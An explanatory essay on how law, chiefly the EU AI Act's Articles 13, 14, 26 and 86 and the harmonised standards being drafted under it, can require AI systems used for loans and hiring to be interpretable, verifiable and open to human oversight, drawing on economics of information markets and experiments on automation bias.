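# Can law require AI systems to be interpretable, verifiable and open to human oversight?

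## Why markets undersupply these properties and what a law can demand instead

Over the past decade legislators have begun to regulate how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Besides forbidding harmful uses, some of their laws require that people be able to understand what a system does (interpretability), check what its maker claims for it (verifiability), and overrule it (human oversight). The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest example. Authorities responsible for aircraft, weapons and government computers made similar demands of ordinary software decades earlier.

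A bank might buy a model to score loan applicants. The model takes the income, debts and years in work on an application and estimates the chance that the applicant will default. A loan officer sees the score and approves or refuses the loan.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system produced an output. If the model adds up points for eight facts about the applicant, the officer can see which facts lost the applicant the most points. If the model is a large neural network, she cannot, and the bank will probably turn to a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method computes afterward, such as a ranking of the inputs that seem to have mattered most. That account may not match how the model works, and it may not help the reader much. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), a paper on mortgage approvals, notes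 that numeric rankings often fail to connect the facts of a case to the decision rule in a way a broad audience can act on.

Verifiability is the degree to which someone other than the developer can establish that a system meets a stated specification. The bank could run the model on ten thousand old loans and confirm the vendor's error rate. Formal verification goes further and requires a mathematical proof, usually machine-checked, that a design or program meets its specification. An engineer might prove that a higher income, with everything else equal, never worsens an applicant's score. Nobody can prove that the model is fair until someone has defined "fair" mathematically.

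Human oversight means that people monitor a system while it is in use and are able to understand, override and stop it. Besides an override button, a loan officer needs to notice when a score is wrong and have the time and authority to act. Automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output, makes this harder. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a simple points table that refuses applicants with no officer involved is interpretable but has no human oversight.

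### Why buyers may not pay

A buyer who cannot see a quality will not pay extra for it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show that this can stop trade altogether. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each seller values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so there is a single price p, and only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. For any p up to 2, the average quality on offer is p/2, which a buyer values at 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4, less than the price. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average quality is 1, which is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Buyers would therefore lose on average at any price, so no cars are sold.

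Scoring models have the same problem as cars. A vendor that spends a year making its model interpretable has to sell at the same price as one that has added a plausible but misleading explanation, because buyers cannot tell the difference. The first vendor cannot recover the cost, so it does not make its next model interpretable.

The bank is in one respect worse off than the car buyer, who eventually learns what he bought. Economists call purchases where the buyer doesn't learn this credence goods. The standard example, in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), is a garage, where the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* lists software among the prime examples, and *Contesting fake news* (2025) uses the narrower term "label credence goods" for those whose attributes stay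 hidden even after use. As borrowers repay or default, the bank will learn how accurate its model is, at least for the loans it makes. It will not learn from repayments whether the explanations matched the model's workings, or whether its officers would have caught a bad score.

A bank that could see all this might still not want to pay, since much of the harm falls on the applicant. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), users had little interest in counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for another outcome, unless the outcome was bad, such as a refused loan. The refused applicant wants the reason but has no say in which model the bank buys. Car exhaust posed the same problem. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* recounts how Phil Myers, head of the car engineers' professional society,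 argued in 1970 that buyers would not voluntarily pay extra for lower emissions, so the government had to intervene.

These properties also have drawbacks. Oversight takes staff time. Erlei, Cau and colleagues observe in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) that opaque models often predict better than inherently interpretable ones, though interpretable models make it easier to find and fix errors in the data. The loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model will therefore vary.

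The most direct evidence on demand comes from Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's risk predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, roughly 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to choose the scores and to avoid the explanations. That difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced demographic ones, so the participants were not avoiding information in general. They had a reason to avoid the explanations, because those who learned that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising advice.

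In a second experiment, Chan removed fairness as a consideration and asked what participants would pay for an explanation that could improve their accuracy. When they received free private information that made the explanation more useful, their offers fell by 25.6%. Offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenter walked them through the logic. A bank's procurement department may reason better than these participants, but the result suggests that demand can fall short even where the explanation would have paid for itself.

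### The case for leaving it to the market

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, however, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that market forces will be the main driver of human control, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and are gone. The example only partly supports their prediction, because they also say that a big part of why Cruise fell behind was the loss of its licence, which a regulator took away.

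They also accept that markets fail where companies can push the cost of poor safety onto others, or where consumers cannot judge safety. They contrast transport, where it is fairly easy to trace a harm to a product, with social media, where it is very hard. Loan scoring looks more like social media in this respect, because an applicant whom a model wrongly refuses may never find out.

Markets have remedies of their own. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that expert sellers have reason to deal honestly under a few conditions, one of which is that customers can verify what they received or that liability protects them against inadequate service. There is also an argument that good sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily. If quality is verifiable and disclosure is free, buyers take silence as a bad sign, so every seller except the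 worst discloses. Erlei and colleagues review why this often fails in practice. Sellers publish favourable benchmarks, hide unfavourable ones, or make their products too complicated to compare.

To find out why a market undersupplies a property such as interpretability, researchers could tell buyers, at no charge, which systems have it and observe what they buy. If buyers pay a premium for those systems, the market lacked only information, and a trustworthy label may be enough. If they do not, either the property is not worth its cost to anyone, or its value goes to people outside the sale. Only measuring the harm its absence causes those people can distinguish these two explanations.

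Erlei and colleagues let participants delegate decisions to AI systems from a pool of ten, some of them bad. Showing each system's accuracy score improved participants' choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. But in the pool with the most bad systems, even participants who saw every quality indicator delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with full delegation. Still, they used information about a quality that benefited them. In Chan's experiment, by contrast, many participants whose earnings depended on repayment chose not to see explanations they could have had. The most likely interpretation is that better labels can make markets reward accuracy but will do much less for a property that mainly benefits the applicant. Neither experiment tested oversight or a real market, though the US government's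 failed attempt to create a market for high-security computers comes close to such a test.

### What a law can demand

A legislator who decides to intervene must then choose which stage of a firm's activity to regulate. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides that activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage they target.

A property requirement is a legal duty to give a product a stated feature. The law can prescribe the design, as California did when it required new vehicles to carry on-board diagnostics, a computer system that monitors the emissions controls (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). Prescribed designs are easy to inspect, but they remove the incentive to look for something cheaper or better. The law can instead set a performance level and let firms choose how to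 meet it, as when it limits workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical. This works only if the regulator can measure the result.

A process requirement is a duty to carry out and record certain activities. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and their leading example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry plants to identify their own hazards, choose the points in production where they could control those hazards, set limits for each point, and keep records. The regulator reviews the plan and the records, and may also take samples.

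A disclosure requirement makes a firm give specified information to users, authorities or the public. Restaurant hygiene grades are one example, and Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that displaying them prominently improved hygiene and led customers to choose cleaner restaurants. A firm can sell a poor product and still comply fully, as long as it discloses the poor quality.

Here is how each might apply to the loan model, with requirements invented for illustration:

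| Kind of requirement | Possible rule for the loan model | What an inspector examines |
|---|---|---|
| Property: prescribed design | The model must be a points table with at most ten factors | The model |
| Property: performance level | Loan officers must catch nine in ten wrong scores planted in a test | Test results |
| Process | The vendor must assess risks, record them and review them yearly | Plans and records |
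| Disclosure | The bank must publish the model's error rate | The publication, and the data behind it |

Coglianese and Lazer argue that process requirements are most useful when outputs are hard to measure and firms differ too much for one prescribed design to suit them all. Both conditions fit AI fairly well, which helps explain why so much AI law takes this form. But firms may plan and then do nothing. A Massachusetts law, for example, required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals and to get each plan certified, but not to follow the plans.

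Some performance rules require what industry cannot yet deliver. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as a limit that firms must reach by a set date with technology that the rule leaves unspecified, or that has worked only in experiments or pilots. The best-known case is the US Clean Air Act as Congress amended it in 1970. It required 90% cuts in three exhaust pollutants by 1975, although in 1970 it was not clear how anyone would achieve them. Time reported in 1973 that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had given carmakers an extra year, with interim standards. Even so, the share of new cars with catalytic converters rose from zero in the 1974 model year to more than 80% in 1975. A better catalyst that also reduced nitrogen oxides followed in 1981.

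It helped a great deal that exhaust is measurable. Today manufacturers must submit test data before they sell a model, and the agencies measure emissions from cars already in use and can order a recall. A law that demanded full interpretability of large neural networks would also be technology-forcing, but there is no agreed way to measure how well a person understands a model.

### What an inspector can see

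Oversight is harder still. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing certain systems be able to override them. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) points out that this is a standard of capability and that "a regulator can verify it no better than a client can". The regulator can see that the bank assigned someone to the task and trained them. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in how companies meet such duties, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Bauer. If the loan model is right 99 times in 100, the officer loses the habit of looking for the hundredth case, and her training record won't show this.

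Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament ruptures from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Showing users an explanation does not prove oversight either. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on an experiment with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. It suggested that people may make worse decisions with systems that explain their reasoning than with systems that only make a recommendation.

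But the clinicians' study also shows that "no better" is too strong, because the researchers measured how well people resisted a machine's mistakes. They used a controlled trial and cases with known answers, and a regulator with the budget and legal power could run a similar trial. This would be harder in lending, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so nobody learns whether the refusal was right. Checking before sale is also difficult because the ability to overrule the model depends partly on the bank's staff, whom the vendor's assessor has never met.

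Formal verification is at the other extreme. An assessor can run the proof through a checker without taking the developer's word for anything, and is left with the question of whether the specification asked for the right thing. Most legal demands on AI fall somewhere between these two cases. For any of them, four questions help to predict whether the law will change the product or only the paperwork:

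- What does the text demand: a property, a process or a disclosure?
- Can an assessor check it on the product itself?
- How did developers respond?
- How could they avoid it?

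## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act takes its method from European product-safety law. A company that sells lifts in the EU must design them to meet basic requirements, assess them before sale, and answer to national inspectors afterward. The Act extends this method to high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose failures could injure people or violate their rights. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. In the loan example, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

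A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by other EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, including education, employment and essential services such as credit, so the loan model is high-risk. According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

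Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if the provider itself judges that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks a decision that a person has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to a checking tool as well. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which should rule it out for most credit and hiring tools. For other systems, the boundary is unclear. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

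### Articles 13 and 14, clause by clause

Article 13(1), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to design and build high-risk systems that operate transparently enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This is a performance requirement for a property of the system, but the article sets no performance level, such as how many users must interpret how many outputs correctly.

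The rest of Article 13 concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, its foreseeable risks, the measures for human oversight, maintenance, and how to read the logs. Some items are conditional, such as the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, which the instructions must describe only "where applicable".

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the oversight duties. Paragraph 1 is again a design duty, requiring that the system be built so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table sorts these clauses and two later articles that bind deployers.

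| Clause | What it demands | Kind of requirement | What an assessor could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Property, no level stated | Whether users read outputs correctly |
| 13(2)–(3) | Instructions with listed contents | Disclosure | The instructions |
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively | Property, no level stated | The interface, and trials with overseers |
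| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand its limits and detect anomalies | Property and disclosure | Monitoring tools and instructions |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Disputed | Warnings, interface, trials with overseers |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Property, no level stated | Whether overseers read outputs correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Property | The override control |
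| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can stop the system in a safe state | Property, close to a prescribed design | The stop function |
| 26 | Deployers follow instructions, assign competent overseers and monitor | Mainly process | Records and staffing |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | Disclosure | The explanation |

The stop function is the easiest to check. An assessor can press the button during a run and see what state the system ends up in. The override control is nearly as easy to check, although whether a loan officer dares to use it depends on the bank.

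A provider can meet much of this list through written instructions. Article 14(3) allows it to build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A provider could therefore build a stop button and leave most of the rest to the manual. Article 14(1) limits this somewhat because it requires oversight to be effective, and a manual will not achieve that if the officer sees only a number.

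Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, is firmer than Article 14. As reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, it states that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. An assessor could test both on the product. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, and Article 14 does not repeat this language.

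Article 14 also requires that, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

### Does Article 13 require an interpretable model?

On a strict reading of Article 13(1), a provider may not sell a high-risk system whose model nobody can interpret. Paragraph 1 concerns how the provider designs the system, while paragraphs 2 and 3 concern the instructions. If good instructions were enough, paragraph 1 would add nothing, and courts are reluctant to read a clause as redundant. Article 14(4)(c) supports the strict reading because it requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. An overseer who relies on a post-hoc explanation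 that misdescribes the model misinterprets the output.

The lenient reading is that good documentation is enough. Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output, but not necessarily the model. A loan officer can make sense of a 12% default risk without knowing how the model works if she knows that about 12 in 100 such applicants defaulted in testing. Article 13(1) also ties the degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter, and none of those duties requires a bank to explain a model's inner workings. The instructions have to describe explanation features only "where applicable", so some lawful high-risk systems presumably have none.

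The text fits a position between these two better than either one. "Where applicable" is hard to explain if every high-risk system needs an inherently interpretable model. But Article 13(3)(d), which has no such qualifier, requires the instructions to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, which presupposes that the provider has built some. On this reading, the vendor of an opaque loan model would have to add a feature, such as a display that compares the applicant with similar past cases, and have grounds for believing that loan officers read it correctly.

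European standards may eventually settle the question, but most are unfinished. Meanwhile, a provider risks little by adopting the lenient reading, because in most cases it decides for itself whether its system complies.

### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 13 serves the bank, but the applicant's own right is in Article 86, which entitles some people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only when the deployer has based a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

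A bank might try to comply without examining how the model reached its score. It could write that the model put the applicant's risk at 12%, that the bank's limit is 8%, and that an officer agreed with the refusal. That describes the role of the system, but it probably doesn't give the main elements of the decision if the applicant's debts drove the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that here, the applicant would need to know about the debts' effect on the score.

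The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article may therefore have limited practical effect, since the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already contains an equivalent right.

### Who has to make oversight work

Article 26 sets out the bank's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use the system in accordance with its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed is dangerous, they must suspend it and alert the provider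 and the authorities. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules they already have under financial-services law.

Providers must specify oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act leaves a gap because it does not require deployers to carry them out. They think the duty to follow instructions is too general to clearly cover complex oversight mechanisms, and that the duty to monitor requires only passive observation. Suppose the loan vendor specifies that two officers must review every refusal. On this view, the bank could assign one well-trained officer and ignore the rest of the specification.

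The Act's text gives good grounds for thinking that deployers must implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. Article 13(3)(d) places these measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take appropriate steps to follow those instructions. A bank that ignores the two-officer rule is not following them. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that implementing them is not optional. Because Article 26(1) requires only "appropriate" steps, a deployer could dispute a very expensive measure, but it could hardly disregard the measures altogether.

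A weaker form of the criticism still holds, because the bank's duties depend on what the vendor chose to specify. A vendor that wants to sell to busy banks has reason to specify very little, while one that worries more about being blamed for errors has reason to specify more than any bank will do.

Automation bias makes the division of duties even more awkward. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias. But the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, and its causes include workload, tiredness, training and whether staff are accountable for results. The provider controls only the interface and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual.

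An authority that wanted to punish such a provider would have trouble proving its case. Courts establish other states of mind, such as criminal intent, but a single decision reveals little about awareness. A loan officer who confirms a wrong refusal may have deferred to the model, or she may have studied the file and made the same mistake independently. Bias shows up only across many decisions, and psychologists usually establish it by experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a particular oversight process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Standardised tests might one day be cheaper, but researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

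It can also be hard to know which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider states that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is therefore 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. The recruiter lets the list stand. She may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have noticed that one more woman would have made the rates equal and judged that such a small difference proves nothing. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold, and it has relied more on context than on statistics.

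Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, Laux and Ruschemeier reject the defence that a provider has done its part once it has issued a warning. They want the provider to find out whether its measures work. Expert witnesses could review the conditions in which people worked, for instance by checking timestamps for signs that an officer was not paying attention. They also propose that the European standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures improve as the research does.

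They mention testing each oversight arrangement empirically as a possible gold standard, but doubt that European lawmakers would want to impose the cost. A cheap version, such as planting wrong scores for loan officers to catch, might still be useful. If the planted errors were indisputable, such as an overlooked driving licence, the test would show whether overseers check the output at all, without anyone having to prove what the overseers were aware of. It would not settle arguments about fairness. The test would also need some correct outputs, because overseers who learn to distrust a system may start to overrule it when it is right. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the clause gives providers an incentive to encourage such excessive distrust, at the expense of deployers and applicants.

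### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Providers check their own systems for most of the uses listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in areas 2 to 8, which include hiring and credit scoring, follow an "internal control" procedure that involves no outside body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas later.

Biometric systems (area 1) face a stricter rule. A provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the assessor instead. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which often involves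 a notified body.

Even a notified body starts by assessing the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, but it can run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

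After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities take over its supervision. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they learn of problems through a central EU database, mandatory reports of serious incidents, complaints and whistleblowers. They can investigate a system and have it recalled. If one corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead, with some exceptions. This division comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026.

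Article 99, as reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach their duties. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

Injured people may also be able to sue. The recast Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Manufacturers will be liable, without proof of fault, when a defective product causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Courts will presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the AI Act could help a claimant win. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could sue under the directive, but a refused loan applicant could not, because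 it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

### The dates, and a gap they leave

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, this was because the standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late. No authority has therefore enforced these duties, so there is no record of how developers respond to enforcement.

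Sources differ on when the EU adopted the delay. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The regulation itself is dated 8 July, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists as the date of signature. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), gives 29 May, which matches none of these dates.

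The delay also gives providers more time to use an exemption. If one unit of a system lawfully reaches the EU market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling the same type and model afterward without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor could launch its loan model in November 2027 and sell it for years. The exemption would suit vendors of simple points tables better than vendors of products built on a language model, who will probably want to replace that model before long.

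Article 86 may already apply, because the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general date of 2 August 2026. A refused applicant could therefore ask for an explanation today, but the bank could answer that the rules classifying its model as high-risk are in Section 1 and do not apply until December 2027. Even if the applicant won that argument, the vendor would have no duty under Article 13 before that date to give the bank the information it needs to explain the decision.

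### What a hiring tool would have to change

Suppose a small company sells employers a tool that reads job applications. The tool uses a large language model, rented from another firm, to give each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and write two sentences of reasons. It then emails a rejection to everyone who scores below 60. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system and each employer is a deployer.

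Much of the company's work is writing documentation, which doesn't change the product. The company must state what the tool is for, how accurate it was in testing, what could make it less accurate (perhaps applications in an unusual format), and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. It must also explain how to read the logs and what recruiters should do to oversee the tool.

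The rejection emails do have to change, because a recruiter cannot reverse a rejection that the applicant has already read. The tool should hold its decisions until the recruiter releases them, and let her move any applicant up or down. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly point out that rolling back AI agents in general works only if there is a safe state to return to, and that irreversible actions may leave none. If the recruiter uses the stop function to halt a batch halfway, the unread applications should go to a manual queue and not stay in the system with a score of zero.

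The score is harder to fix. A recruiter can't tell what a 58 means, and the two sentences of reasons are a post-hoc explanation that may not describe what produced the number. On the lenient reading of Article 13, the company could keep both the score and the reasons and add a page to the manual about how to use scores. On the intermediate reading, it would have to redesign the output. For example, the model could judge each of the employer's criteria separately and quote the passage in the application that supports each judgement, and a fixed formula could then add up the points. The language model would be as opaque as before, but the recruiter could check each judgement against the quoted passage and see how the total was calculated.

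That would help her catch an overlooked qualification, but it would do less to expose a bias spread across thousands of applications. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities, and a recruiter who reads one CV at a time could easily miss such a pattern. Since Article 14(4)(a) covers detecting anomalies, her tool should also compare selection rates between groups and alert her when they diverge, or when scores shift after the model's supplier updates it. The Digital Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias where strictly necessary.

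To counter automation bias, the company could display a banner reminding recruiters that the tool makes mistakes, or it could hide each score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion. The banner costs almost nothing. Hiding the score would probably do more to make her think, but it slows her down, and employers buy the tool to save time. A company that reads Article 14(4)(b) as a duty to notify will choose the banner.

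Gardhouse and colleagues argue that system providers cannot easily meet Article 14 without detailed knowledge of the underlying model, and that the Act's separate duties on makers of general-purpose models do not give providers enough of that knowledge. The company can test the rented model from outside, but it may have to guess why the model gets certain applications wrong.

It then assesses its own compliance, because the Act assigns hiring systems to the internal control procedure. After the launch, an inspector could confirm in an afternoon that the system holds the emails for a person to review and that the stop function works. To find out whether recruiters interpret the scores correctly, the inspector would have to test them, and the Act does not define a passing result.

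## The European standards that turn the articles into tests

Harmonised standards should eventually define what counts as a passing result. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write these standards at the European Commission's request. EU product law is designed so that legislators state the result a product must achieve and a committee of experts works out specifications that achieve it. The committee for AI, JTC 21, draws its members from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards.

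### Why a voluntary standard can decide what the law means

Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards. The draft quality management standard in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the alternatives, which include other standards and a technical solution that the provider develops itself. But once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and a provider's own solution does not carry this presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

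If the standard on human oversight required only that the manual warn loan officers about automation bias, the vendor would print the warning. An inspector who believed that officers were still accepting bad scores would then have to prove that the system breached Article 14, which is hard. If the standard instead required officers to catch a set share of planted errors, the vendor would have to run that trial and pass it to get the same protection. The wording of Article 14 is the same in both cases, so JTC 21 will largely determine whether the article changes products.

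The Commission can stop a weak standard by refusing to cite it. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, has pointed out that the Commission must verify that a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover before citing it. Each cited standard also has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements matched there.

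### One standard in three and a half years

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. According to the European Parliament's research service, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

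Part of the reason is that they could not simply adopt existing international standards. In 2024, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), observed in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people whom the AI affects. A bank that manages its own risk well may still wrongly refuse some applicants. The JRC also reported that experts had struggled to agree on what each new standard should cover.

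CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two organisations' technical boards adopted in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also let a draft skip the final formal vote if its public enquiry goes well. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

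Anyone with a stake in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). If the draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will address those comments only in the next version. The first edition could therefore include a clause too vague for any product to fail, even if a critic had pointed out the problem in time, and providers could rely on that edition if the Commission cited it. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

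EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard so far to have been published and cited in the Official Journal. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, already listed it as published in July 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still under development that month.

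EN 18286 is a process standard. Its October 2025 draft requires a provider to assign responsibilities, train staff, control changes, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. It defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, unlike the general management standard ISO 9001, which also includes customers' expectations. The provider must choose an approach to each of the Act's main requirements, including transparency and human oversight, but the draft has no clause devoted to either. An auditor can use it to check whether the loan vendor has a procedure for designing oversight, but would need the missing standards to check whether the oversight works.

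This order of publication suggests that experts find it easier to agree on how a company should organise itself than on how to measure a person's control over a machine. It is only weak evidence that JTC 21 prefers paperwork, because the Commission asked for all ten areas and quality management had the best templates. The draft quality management standard has annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001 and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. For now, a vendor can gain the presumption of conformity for its management system, but it has to make its own case that its product meets Articles 13 and 14.

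### The draft on human oversight

JTC 21 first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, but later split it into three parts. The German standards body DIN published a draft of Part 3, prEN 18229-3, which covers human oversight, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the contents of the draft, which runs to 29 pages, about half of them on oversight itself. DIN sells the full draft from €105.20.

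A clause's heading gives its subject but not how strict it is. European standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so whether a product can fail a clause may depend on a single verb. The table pairs headings from the draft with two invented wordings each, one that a product could fail and one that a provider could satisfy with a document.

| Clause and heading | Wording a product could fail | Wording a document would satisfy |
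|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2 Reaction timeframe | Overseers must manage to intervene within the time available | The provider must estimate the time available |
| 5.2.4 Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | A system too fast for people must have automatic limits | The provider must explain why nobody can intervene |
| 5.4.2 Limitations on residual risk | The provider may leave only minor risks to the deployer | The provider must list the risks it leaves |
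| 5.5.2 Testing for automation bias | Overseers must catch a set share of errors | The provider must run a test and file the result |
| 5.6.1 Output interpretation support for designated persons | Overseers must read sample outputs correctly | The provider must describe how to read outputs |
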